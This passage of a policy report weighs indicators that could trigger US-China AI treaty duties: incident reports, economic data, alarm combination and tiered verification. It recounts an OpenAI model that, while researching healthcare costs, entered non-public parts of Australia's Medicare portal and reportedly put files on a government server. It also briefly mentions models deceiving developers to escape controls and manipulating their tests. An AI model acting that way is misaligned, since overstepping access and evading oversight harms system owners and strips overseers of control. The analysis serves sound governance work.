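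On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs entered non-public parts of the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public two weeks after that. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that he raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late notice. Australia may have caused some of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence of delays in Canberra in officials' emails and texts.

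OpenAI and the Australian government agree on part of what happened. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records. However, their accounts differ on what the model did. By OpenAI's account, it viewed summary statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese adds that it put files on a government server, which investigators were still examining in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Novaknown also notes that the portal exists to give anonymous visitors public data, which makes "hack" a debatable word. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government used it.

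Australia and the United States are allies. The table shows how rivals might argue about the same facts.

| Step | The developer's government could argue | The affected government could argue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Civilian, so in scope | Civilian, so in scope |
| 3. Immediate trigger | The model went too far in a task it had been given | The developer had lost control of it |
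| 4. Pattern | One badly protected portal | Same cause as the Hugging Face attack |
| 5. Harm | File names and statistics, well below level 4 | Tampering with a government server |
| 6. Coordination | Nothing left to contain | Other systems may be affected |
| 7. Permanent damage | None found | Unknown until the investigation ends |
| 8. Near miss | "Alert" at most | "Alert" at least |

The third step would probably decide the result. If the developer lost control, the event goes straight to "escalate" despite the small harm. If it did not, "alert" seems the fairest result. The evidence that would show whether it lost control, such as the model's instructions and the log of its actions, belongs to the developer. The fourth step could also be disputed, because Hollingworth reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. If investigators confirmed this, the affected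 government could present one accident as a campaign.

The definition matters as much as the steps. The incident would not qualify under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because it endangered no life and needed no large-scale response. Two governments could therefore join an incident channel with different but reasonable definitions in mind, and disagree about whether the first case qualifies.

Eighty-four days is almost three months, about as long as detection took in the earlier example of a budget that ran out. The rival in that example at least detected the change itself, whereas Australia learned of the incident because the company told it.

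### Who must report what

Laws in the EU, California and China require some incident reports, but none of them sends the report to a foreign rival.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Operators of the affected network |
| What | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity, with or without AI |
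| To whom | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Cyberspace regulators, and for critical infrastructure also sector regulators and the police |
| How fast | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
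| Does a rival see it? | No | No, apart from anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | No |

China's deadlines, in force since November 2025, are by far the shortest, but they apply to the victim of an incident rather than the developer of the AI. If an American model entered a Chinese ministry's servers and the ministry noticed, the Chinese government should know within hours. If a Chinese model entered a foreign server, these rules would not clearly require its developer to tell anyone. The European and Californian duties apply to the developer, but their deadlines start to run only when the developer learns of the incident.

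Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU and California for mostly requiring confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if somebody is hurt, and deception of the developer is the only category that doesn't require harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Medicare incident would probably not have required a report under either law, although a head of government thought it serious enough to raise at the United Nations.

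China has shown interest in doing more to prepare for AI incidents. Xi called in 2026 for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but would open the channel without waiting for that reporting to improve.

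### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident until the evening of 28 April 1986, almost three days after the explosion. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive dust on their shoes and Swedish officials had asked Moscow for an explanation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that September, requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if a release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would.

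The convention has worked less well when a state had reason to stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state reported an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify other states. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Within days, several Russian stations in the international test-ban monitoring network stopped sending data.

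Other countries learned of all three events anyway, because instruments abroad or near the site picked up radiation. An AI incident has no such signature. The victim may detect an intrusion but not know whose model caused it, and if the model stays inside its developer's network, outsiders see nothing.

### Disease outbreaks

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers a model from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, which states rewrote in 2005 after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, officials ask whether an outbreak has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, poses a significant risk of international spread, and poses a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.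 A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, require notice after a single case, and the Arcadia researchers took the idea for their immediate triggers from this rule.

The WHO's director-general, not the affected state, decides whether an event is an international health emergency, on the advice of an expert committee. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. An AI agreement between two rivals would have no equivalent of the director-general unless they created one.

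These powers helped only partly with Covid-19. They let the WHO ask China for information, but China still controlled most of the evidence. The WHO picked up a notice from Wuhan's health authorities on 31 December 2019, asked Beijing about it, and received a reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but a sequence became public only on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed spread between people on 20 January. The WHO's committee met two days later but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January.

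By contrast, South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and many countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but can't prevent them. Governments that watched this learned that reporting quickly and honestly can lead to economic losses.

### Why the more open country looks more dangerous

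The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen, how many of them people notice and how many of those they report. Suppose country A has 100 incidents a year and reports 60% of them, while country B has 200 and reports 10%. A then reports 60 incidents and B reports 20, so A looks three times as dangerous even though B has twice as many incidents. A trigger set at 50 reports would fire only for A.

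Public counts already have this problem. The AI Incident Database had 861 entries at the end of 2024, half of them added since 2022, according to a January newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which cautions that the database does not record everything that goes wrong with AI. The increase reflects wider use of AI, but probably also more attention from journalists. Such counts can also be loose about what they include. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses news reports to compile a catalogue of AI incidents and hazards, and one entry, OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), is about talks meant to reduce AI risks.

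The bias would probably work against the United States. OpenAI disclosed both the Hugging Face and the Medicare break-ins, and American staff have spoken publicly about weak safety work at their companies. Chinese models may cause fewer incidents, or Chinese companies and officials may publish fewer, and we can't tell which from public evidence. Release practices make it even harder to tell, because a company that runs a closed model can log what the model does, while developers of open-weight models, including many Chinese companies, can't see what people do with their copies.

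For harms that occur continually, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of incidents instead of the number, as banks do with fraud losses. This removes any constant bias in reporting, but a new law that raised the share of incidents reported from 20% to 60% would triple the reported rate without any change in AI.

A trigger would also make the bias worse by discouraging reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists benefits of reporting such as preventing repeats, discovering new risks and estimating insurance risks. All of them depend on candour, and companies and governments are less likely to be candid if a report brings in foreign inspectors. Aviation deals with this by investigating near misses without assigning blame. Rival states could do the same for minor incidents and agree that a report leads only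 to the kind of joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*.

Heavier obligations could then follow when a state hides an incident it should have reported. If a state would lose 10 units by reporting, and its rival would discover a hidden incident one time in five, the loss from being caught has to exceed 50 units before reporting is the better choice. If reporting leads only to a joint review that sets the state back 2 units, that threshold falls to 10. The rival would still have to prove that the other government knew about the incident. In the Medicare case, for instance, OpenAI holds most of the records that would show when it first knew.

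## Economic signals as triggers

Companies and statistical offices already publish economic data about AI, so states could base a trigger on them without sending inspectors or agreeing on a test. The main difficulty is that AI is only one of many influences on spending, sales, jobs and prices.

Economic signals move at different times. Companies invest and sign power contracts before a model exists, and they earn revenue while customers use it. Adoption, productivity and employment change later, as other businesses reorganise their work. Investors try to predict these changes, so share prices and interest rates might move before the other signals.

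### Investment

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and the figures were public within about a month.

Long contracts give earlier notice. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, but only $70 billion of it within 12 months. Companies can also sign power contracts years before delivery begins. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner then planned to restart in 2028.

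Spending is only a rough guide to computing power. Chips deliver more computing power per dollar over time, and Amazon's spending total includes warehouses. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so a treaty indicator based on spending would have shown a small slowdown even though Microsoft's plans had not shrunk.

Reported totals also depend on accounting rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects $150–175 billion in computing payments that its stated total excludes. Including them would raise the total by a sixth to a fifth.

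Governments could disagree about when even a simple trigger will be met. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would pass $250 billion a quarter in early 2027. But they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts for the year leave at most $225 billion for the fourth quarter, little more than they spent in the third. A government that wanted to delay the obligations would cite the forecasts, while its rival would cite the trend.

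### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. Yet Anthropic's models kept improving, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch index.

Revenue depends on prices as well as usage. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If competition halved the price of AI and customers used twice as much, revenue would not change.

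Revenue figures also exclude models that nobody sells. A company may keep its strongest model for its own research, and an army may never pay for a model separately. A revenue trigger could therefore detect the spread of commercial AI but would probably miss the systems a rival fears most.

### Adoption, productivity and jobs

A quarter of US businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These shares count a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that gives half its work to AI agents. They could also keep rising for years even if models stopped improving, because most businesses have yet to adopt existing models.

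Productivity figures depend on which stage of the work researchers measure. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A treaty trigger set at a doubling of programmers' output could have been met by coding activity but not by releases.

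National productivity moves even later. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995. Statistical noise adds to the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly productivity growth varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and AI adds 1 point. To be 95% sure that growth had risen, an analyst would need about

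(1.645 × 1.5 / 1)² ≈ 6 years

of data. If AI added 3 points, one year would be enough, but by then it would already be transforming the economy.

Monthly job figures are faster but noisy. Brooks (2026) notes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that the figure published on 6 November was 165,000 new American jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000. The standard deviation of such surprises is 76,000, so AI could remove 50,000 jobs a month without the change standing out.

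### Other causes

A state that wants to avoid a trigger only has to name another plausible cause. Employment may fall because of tariffs or high interest rates, and demand for electricity may rise because of a hot summer or more electric cars.

Economists usually deal with this by comparing groups that differ in their exposure to AI. Suppose employment falls by 10% among programmers and by 4% among other office workers. An analyst might blame AI for the 6-point difference. The accused government could reply that software companies had hired too many people in earlier years, or that the other office workers were exposed to AI too, so the comparison means little. Both replies might be honest, and testing them could take longer than the lead time.

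Conversely, a government that is behind in AI could blame its rival's AI for every lost job, because nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without that AI.

### Share prices in autumn 2026

The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). AI models set new records in those months, so anyone using chip shares to track AI progress would have got the direction wrong.

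Investors were pricing profit, and they may still have been right about that. Brooks links the November sell-off to fears of tighter regulation and permits for data centres after the US midterm elections. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Its advertising growth had slowed, but it had kept its AI spending plans.

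*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives four reasons why share prices are a poor guide to AI progress. Shares are worthless if AI kills everyone. A government might seize the profits of a successful AI company, or the company might have promised to give them away. The company may not be listed, although this matters less since Anthropic went public in November. Finally, faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could move either way.

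A trigger would also change the price it depends on. If inspections began when a company's share price reached $200, and inspections would cut the company's profits, investors would pay less for the shares as the price approached $200. The price might never reach $200, even if the company had made a great advance. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed this problem in 2010, in the context of bank regulators who act on market prices.

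### The interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues think real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation, are a better guide. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases fewer people lend, so borrowers have to pay more. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule, here with an added term for extinction:

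r = ρ + δ + g/σ

In this formula, *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's preference for spending now rather than later, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Chow and colleagues estimate 1/σ at about 0.53 on average, using bond yields and surveys of growth forecasts. They define beneficial transformative AI as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. If everyone became certain that growth was about to jump from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 percentage points (28 × 0.53).

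Actual rates are far lower. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin gives the US 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He attributes the rise mainly to monetary policy and sees no sign that investors confidently expect such growth.

Rates respond much less if people only consider a transformation possible. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a bond's payment might be worth nothing to its owner after extinction, or in a world where everyone can have whatever they want. If investors think there is a probability *p* of either outcome before a bond matures in *h* years, its price falls by a fraction *p*, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/h:

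| Probability before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield (percentage points) | Rise in 30-year yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

A one-in-four chance of transformation within 30 years would therefore raise the 30-year yield by only about one percentage point. Ordinary economic events can hide a change of that size. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* that many estimates of the natural real rate, the rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, have also risen by about a percentage point since 2020, and that they could not explain most of the rise.

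Critics also question whether expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI led to treatments that greatly extended life, people might save more now to afford them later, which would tend to lower rates. By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people racing to build wealth before AI replaces labour, because wealthier people would control more of the AI workers. In that model, the race raises interest rates further than expected growth alone would.

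The evidence mostly suggests that interest rates fall around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading American laboratories released models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Christensen and Rudebusch found that their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news.

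These results depend partly on which releases researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, but that they rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight model. When both kinds are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Since many leading Chinese models are open, the two governments could get opposite results by choosing different lists of releases.

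Economists have several explanations for the falls. PIMCO, a large bond investor, suggests that workers may save more because they fear losing their jobs, and that faster growth could make government debt safer by raising tax revenue. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. American central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest, while its chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which implies lower rates.

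The Ramsey argument probably holds when investors are nearly certain of an enormous change in growth, but governments would then have little need for the bond market as an indicator. For smaller changes, observers cannot agree on what a movement in rates means, even though every price is public.

The US 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026). In August, analysts quoted in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) had blamed high yields on government deficits, expected rate rises, economic growth and borrowing by AI companies. By then, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds, twice as much as in all of 2025. Such borrowing can raise rates even if no investor expects AI to transform the economy.

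Brooks tested the borrowing explanation against the November fall in AI shares. Expected interest rates for the decade starting in ten years did not fall when the shares did, so he blamed government deficits. Ten days later, in *The Fed Is Making a Terrible Mistake*, he attributed the latest rise in real rates to cheaper oil and the Federal Reserve. Yet yields had dropped in October when investors sold AI shares and bought government bonds for safety, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). If a treaty had set a trigger at a real yield of 3%, the Federal Reserve could have set it off by raising interest rates.

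### What each side can read

China can learn a great deal from American company accounts. Listed companies publish quarterly results and must file audited accounts every year. The quarterly figures are usually unaudited, as Anthropic's were. Private companies and secret government programmes disclose much less, and Anthropic's detailed accounts became public only because it wanted to sell shares.

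Washington gets a less complete picture of China. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu publish regular accounts, and the AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax have done so since listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. But DeepSeek, which belongs to a hedge fund's owners, and ByteDance, one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, are both private. Huawei's annual report doesn't give separate sales for AI chips. The published amounts are also far smaller than the American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The four American companies spent that much in just over three weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

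The United States and China have already arranged for American inspectors to read confidential Chinese business records. For years Beijing stopped the US audit regulator from inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. After Luckin Coffee, one of those companies, admitted in 2020 to inventing about $300 million of sales, Congress threatened to remove such companies from American exchanges. Beijing agreed to inspections in 2022. More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they examined. China had a strong commercial reason to agree, which an AI treaty might not provide.

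Outsiders trust China's official statistics less than they trust the accounts of its largest companies. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador that he preferred to follow electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because regional output figures were "man-made". Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song estimated in 2019 that official figures had overstated China's growth by almost two percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. Local officials had a reason to exaggerate because they were rewarded for meeting growth targets.

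John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel are less critical. They compared China's official output figures with other countries' records of their exports to China, and found that the figures had become more informative after 2008. The two findings are compatible if the statistics overstate growth but still track its changes. A trigger based on a change in growth would then be safer than one based on its level.

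A government can also stop publishing an indicator or change how it is calculated. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3%. Publication resumed five months later with a rate of 14.9% that excluded students. There may be good reasons to exclude them, but if the rate had been a trigger, the revision alone could have brought it below the threshold.

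Market prices are easy to see, but governments can influence them. Chinese state funds buy shares to steady the market, and limits on moving money abroad make Chinese interest rates a poor measure of what investors worldwide expect.

### A duty to consult

Investment is the most useful of these signals for prompting consultation, because companies report it regularly, often before the data centres it pays for are running. The two governments could agree to meet within 30 days whenever AI investment by either country's largest companies grew by more than 50% in a year. Each would explain what the money was for, and a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting. The threshold would be based on each country's own growth because the United States would pass a shared dollar threshold long before China. The American companies' 84% rise would already have met the growth threshold if their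 AI spending grew as fast as their total spending.

A sharp rise in AI revenue could prompt the same questions. Adoption, productivity and employment would suit a yearly review in which both sides check whether AI is affecting the economy as they expected. Share prices and interest rates are too hard to interpret even for a yearly review.

None of these statistics could safely trigger a heavy obligation, such as inspections or a limit on training. The state facing the obligation could always attribute the change to another cause, and nobody could quickly disprove it. Individual contracts are more promising because they avoid this problem. If a company signs for a gigawatt of electricity at one site, nobody has to work out why national power demand rose. The two governments could bind themselves to notify each other of every such contract, including those signed by private companies and armies.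 A state could still hide a contract or split it into smaller ones, so notification would work best where the other state could later check the site by satellite.

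## Where the indicators agree and clash, and how they could be combined

No indicator does well on every test. The table below compares all six and adds a column for how close each is to the danger an agreement would be meant to prevent.

| Indicator | Observability | Lead time | Disputability | Closeness to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | High for large sites, low for national totals: cooling equipment is visible, chips are not | Long: a data centre usually takes over a year to build | Low for one site, high for a country: states can argue about rented chips | Far: the same chips can train models or serve customers |
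| Training compute | Low: outsiders can't tell training from other uses | Medium: developers can estimate it before a run | Medium: the formulas are clear, but developers can split runs | Medium: more efficient training weakens the link |
| Capability tests | High for open models, none for secret ones | Short: the model already exists | High: scores depend on setup and effort | Close: tests measure the dangerous ability |
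| Pretraining loss | Low: a rival needs the base model | Short at the 2026 pace, longer with declared forecasts | High: developers can distort it cheaply | Medium: it misses gains from later training |
| Incident reports | Medium: victims notice some incidents, but developers hold the logs | Short or none: harm may have begun | High: cause and severity are open to argument | Closest: something has already gone wrong |
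| Economic data | High for listed companies, low for secret projects | Long for investment, none for productivity | High: there is always another possible cause | Far: spending and sales say little about what a model can do |

### The visible signs are far from the danger

Rivals can most easily track large data centres and company accounts, but these indicators are the least direct evidence of danger. The most direct indicators are capability tests and incidents, and most of the evidence for them is on the developer's own computers. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that missiles and warheads have signatures a rival can detect, whereas a model's dangerous abilities are in its weights, which fit on a few hard drives.

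Lead time follows much the same pattern, because developers need chips and money before they have a model. A visible sign can therefore give more than a year's warning of a danger that may never appear. Disputability doesn't follow the pattern, because governments can argue about who owns a rented chip as well as about whether a developer lost control of its model.

Private evidence isn't always the most relevant. Training compute and pretraining loss, for example, are hard to see from outside but only moderately close to the danger, though a developer can report either as a single number without handing over its model. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are the opposite case, because a rival can test them directly. But if a bad test result led to inspections, Chinese companies would have a reason to stop publishing their weights, and that access might end.

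### What two alarms are worth

Since no indicator is both visible and close to the danger, negotiators would probably want to use several. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on a list of early-warning signs, such as unusual growth in computing, AI doing more AI research by itself, and models getting better at manipulating their tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause. Such a list needs a rule for how many signs must appear to trigger the slowdown or pause.

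Suppose, with invented figures, that the two governments review the evidence regularly and that the danger is present in 5% of reviews. An indicator raises an alarm in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. If *p* is the prior chance of danger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance of danger after an alarm is

P = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In 1,000 reviews there would be 50 dangerous cases and 950 harmless ones. The indicator would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm would mean only a 32% chance of danger, even though the indicator is right nine times out of ten. The parties could also combine two or three such indicators. If the indicators are independent, the results are:

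| Rule | Dangerous cases detected | Harmless cases with an alarm | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% | 81% |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% | 22% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 3% | 65% |

Requiring both indicators to raise an alarm makes each warning much more likely to be correct, but misses almost one danger in five. Accepting an alarm from either one misses almost nothing, but nearly four in five warnings are false. Requiring alarms from two of three indicators looks like the best compromise, although the parties would have to find three that are independent.

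False alarms also accumulate over repeated reviews. With four reviews a year, a single indicator would raise at least one false alarm in 34% of harmless years. Requiring two indicators to trigger together would reduce that to 4%, which is a strong argument for doing so.

The drawback of requiring two indicators is that the parties have to wait for the slower one. If a chip count passes its trigger 15 months before the danger and a test result passes its trigger 4 months before, the parties get only 4 months' warning. If new obligations then take 3 months to put into force, 1 month is left for everything else.

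The two governments may also draw different conclusions from the same alarms, even if both reason correctly. After two independent alarms, a government that began with a 1% prior would put the chance of danger at 45%, while one that began with 20% would put it at 95%. A treaty should therefore attach duties to the alarms, so that the parties don't have to agree on how likely danger is.

### Alarms with a common cause

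These figures assume that the two indicators err independently. Indicators that share a data source break this assumption. For example, outsiders can use an estimate of a country's chips to calculate an upper limit on its training compute, so if they overcount the chips, both figures will be too high. If the second indicator repeats the first in half of all cases, two alarms mean a 45% chance of danger instead of 81%. If it always repeats the first, the chance stays at 32%, the same as after one alarm.

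Indicators with separate sources can still be wrong at the same time. Chip sales, power contracts and AI revenue may all rise if millions of people start using chatbots, so one harmless boom could set off three alarms.

Deception similarly makes indicators miss the same dangers. A state that hides a training run will probably also silence its staff and withhold its test results. If the two indicators each detect 90% of dangers but always miss the same ones, accepting a signal from either still detects only 90%. Detection rates measured on honest companies would be too optimistic for a state that is trying to cheat.

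Parties should therefore choose indicators that fail for different reasons. Satellite images of a site and capability tests run inside it are a good pair, because they rely on different evidence and people. METR's time horizon and the Epoch index are a poor pair, because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The measures Kaplan would use alongside pretraining loss cover different abilities, but they all depend on access to the same company.

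### Different thresholds for different jobs

Experts on AI policy mostly agree that one threshold isn't enough. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD asked 379 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and 166 rated at least some of them.

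A single training compute threshold scored −0.53, and a single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67. Respondents generally wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes. One might be used to decide whether a model needs a closer look, and others to decide whether it needs more safeguards or whether work on it should pause. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The most popular statement, with a score of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

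Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents supported it (0.79). Respondents agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), almost as strongly as they agreed that verification matters.

The survey is weaker evidence for a treaty than for a domestic law. It predates most of the systems that now worry governments, and Schuett and colleagues admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also didn't ask how two hostile states should use thresholds. Almost a third of respondents were neutral on whether thresholds need numbers. Regulators can manage without numbers because they have the authority to interpret a vague rule, but rival states have no such authority over each other.

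### A tiered design

Weak evidence can justify a cheap duty but not an expensive one. If a duty prevents harm only when the danger is real, it is worth starting when the harm it would prevent is at least 1/P times its cost. With a 22% chance of danger, that means about 4.6 times, and with 81% about 1.2 times. The parties could therefore use visible but distant indicators to start talks, and keep inspections and limits for evidence closer to the danger. This is an illustration, with invented thresholds:

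| Tier | What opens it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Visible cooling at one site passes 500 megawatts, or either state reports a serious incident | A meeting within 30 days |
| Managed access | The two sides still disagree after the meeting | A joint team checks one agreed claim at the site |
| Obligations | A model at the site passes an agreed test of dangerous ability | Both states admit permanent inspectors and declare large training runs |

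If the count, the incident reports and the test were independent and each had the error rates used above, and if every first-tier alarm led to a test, the design would detect 89% of dangers, and obligations would be justified 71% of the time. In 1,000 reviews, the parties would hold about 230 consultations but take on obligations only about 63 times. Requiring just one count and one test would detect only 81% of dangers, because a dangerous model trained on a small site would never reach the second tier.

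Managed access is an inspection limited in scope to protect unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of such an inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random. A joint AI team would need an equally narrow task. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by a firm that works on verification, suggests checking the claim that a set of chips only runs finished models and does no training.

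Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, favour the same approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They examine how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and warn that some are more mature than others.

For now the team would have to rely mainly on people. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdown, until better tools allowed them to reopen. The tiered design would require less, because data centres would keep running while the team worked. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever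 Politicians Are* predicts that inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware and records would make secret training runs extremely difficult. That is more plausible for permanent inspectors than for a team on a short visit.

### One contested case

Suppose country A's satellites show that cooling at one of country B's sites has passed 500 megawatts. A takes a month to confirm the figure, then asks for a meeting, which B attends a month later. B says the site is used only to answer customers' questions. A doesn't believe this, and the disagreement triggers the second tier.

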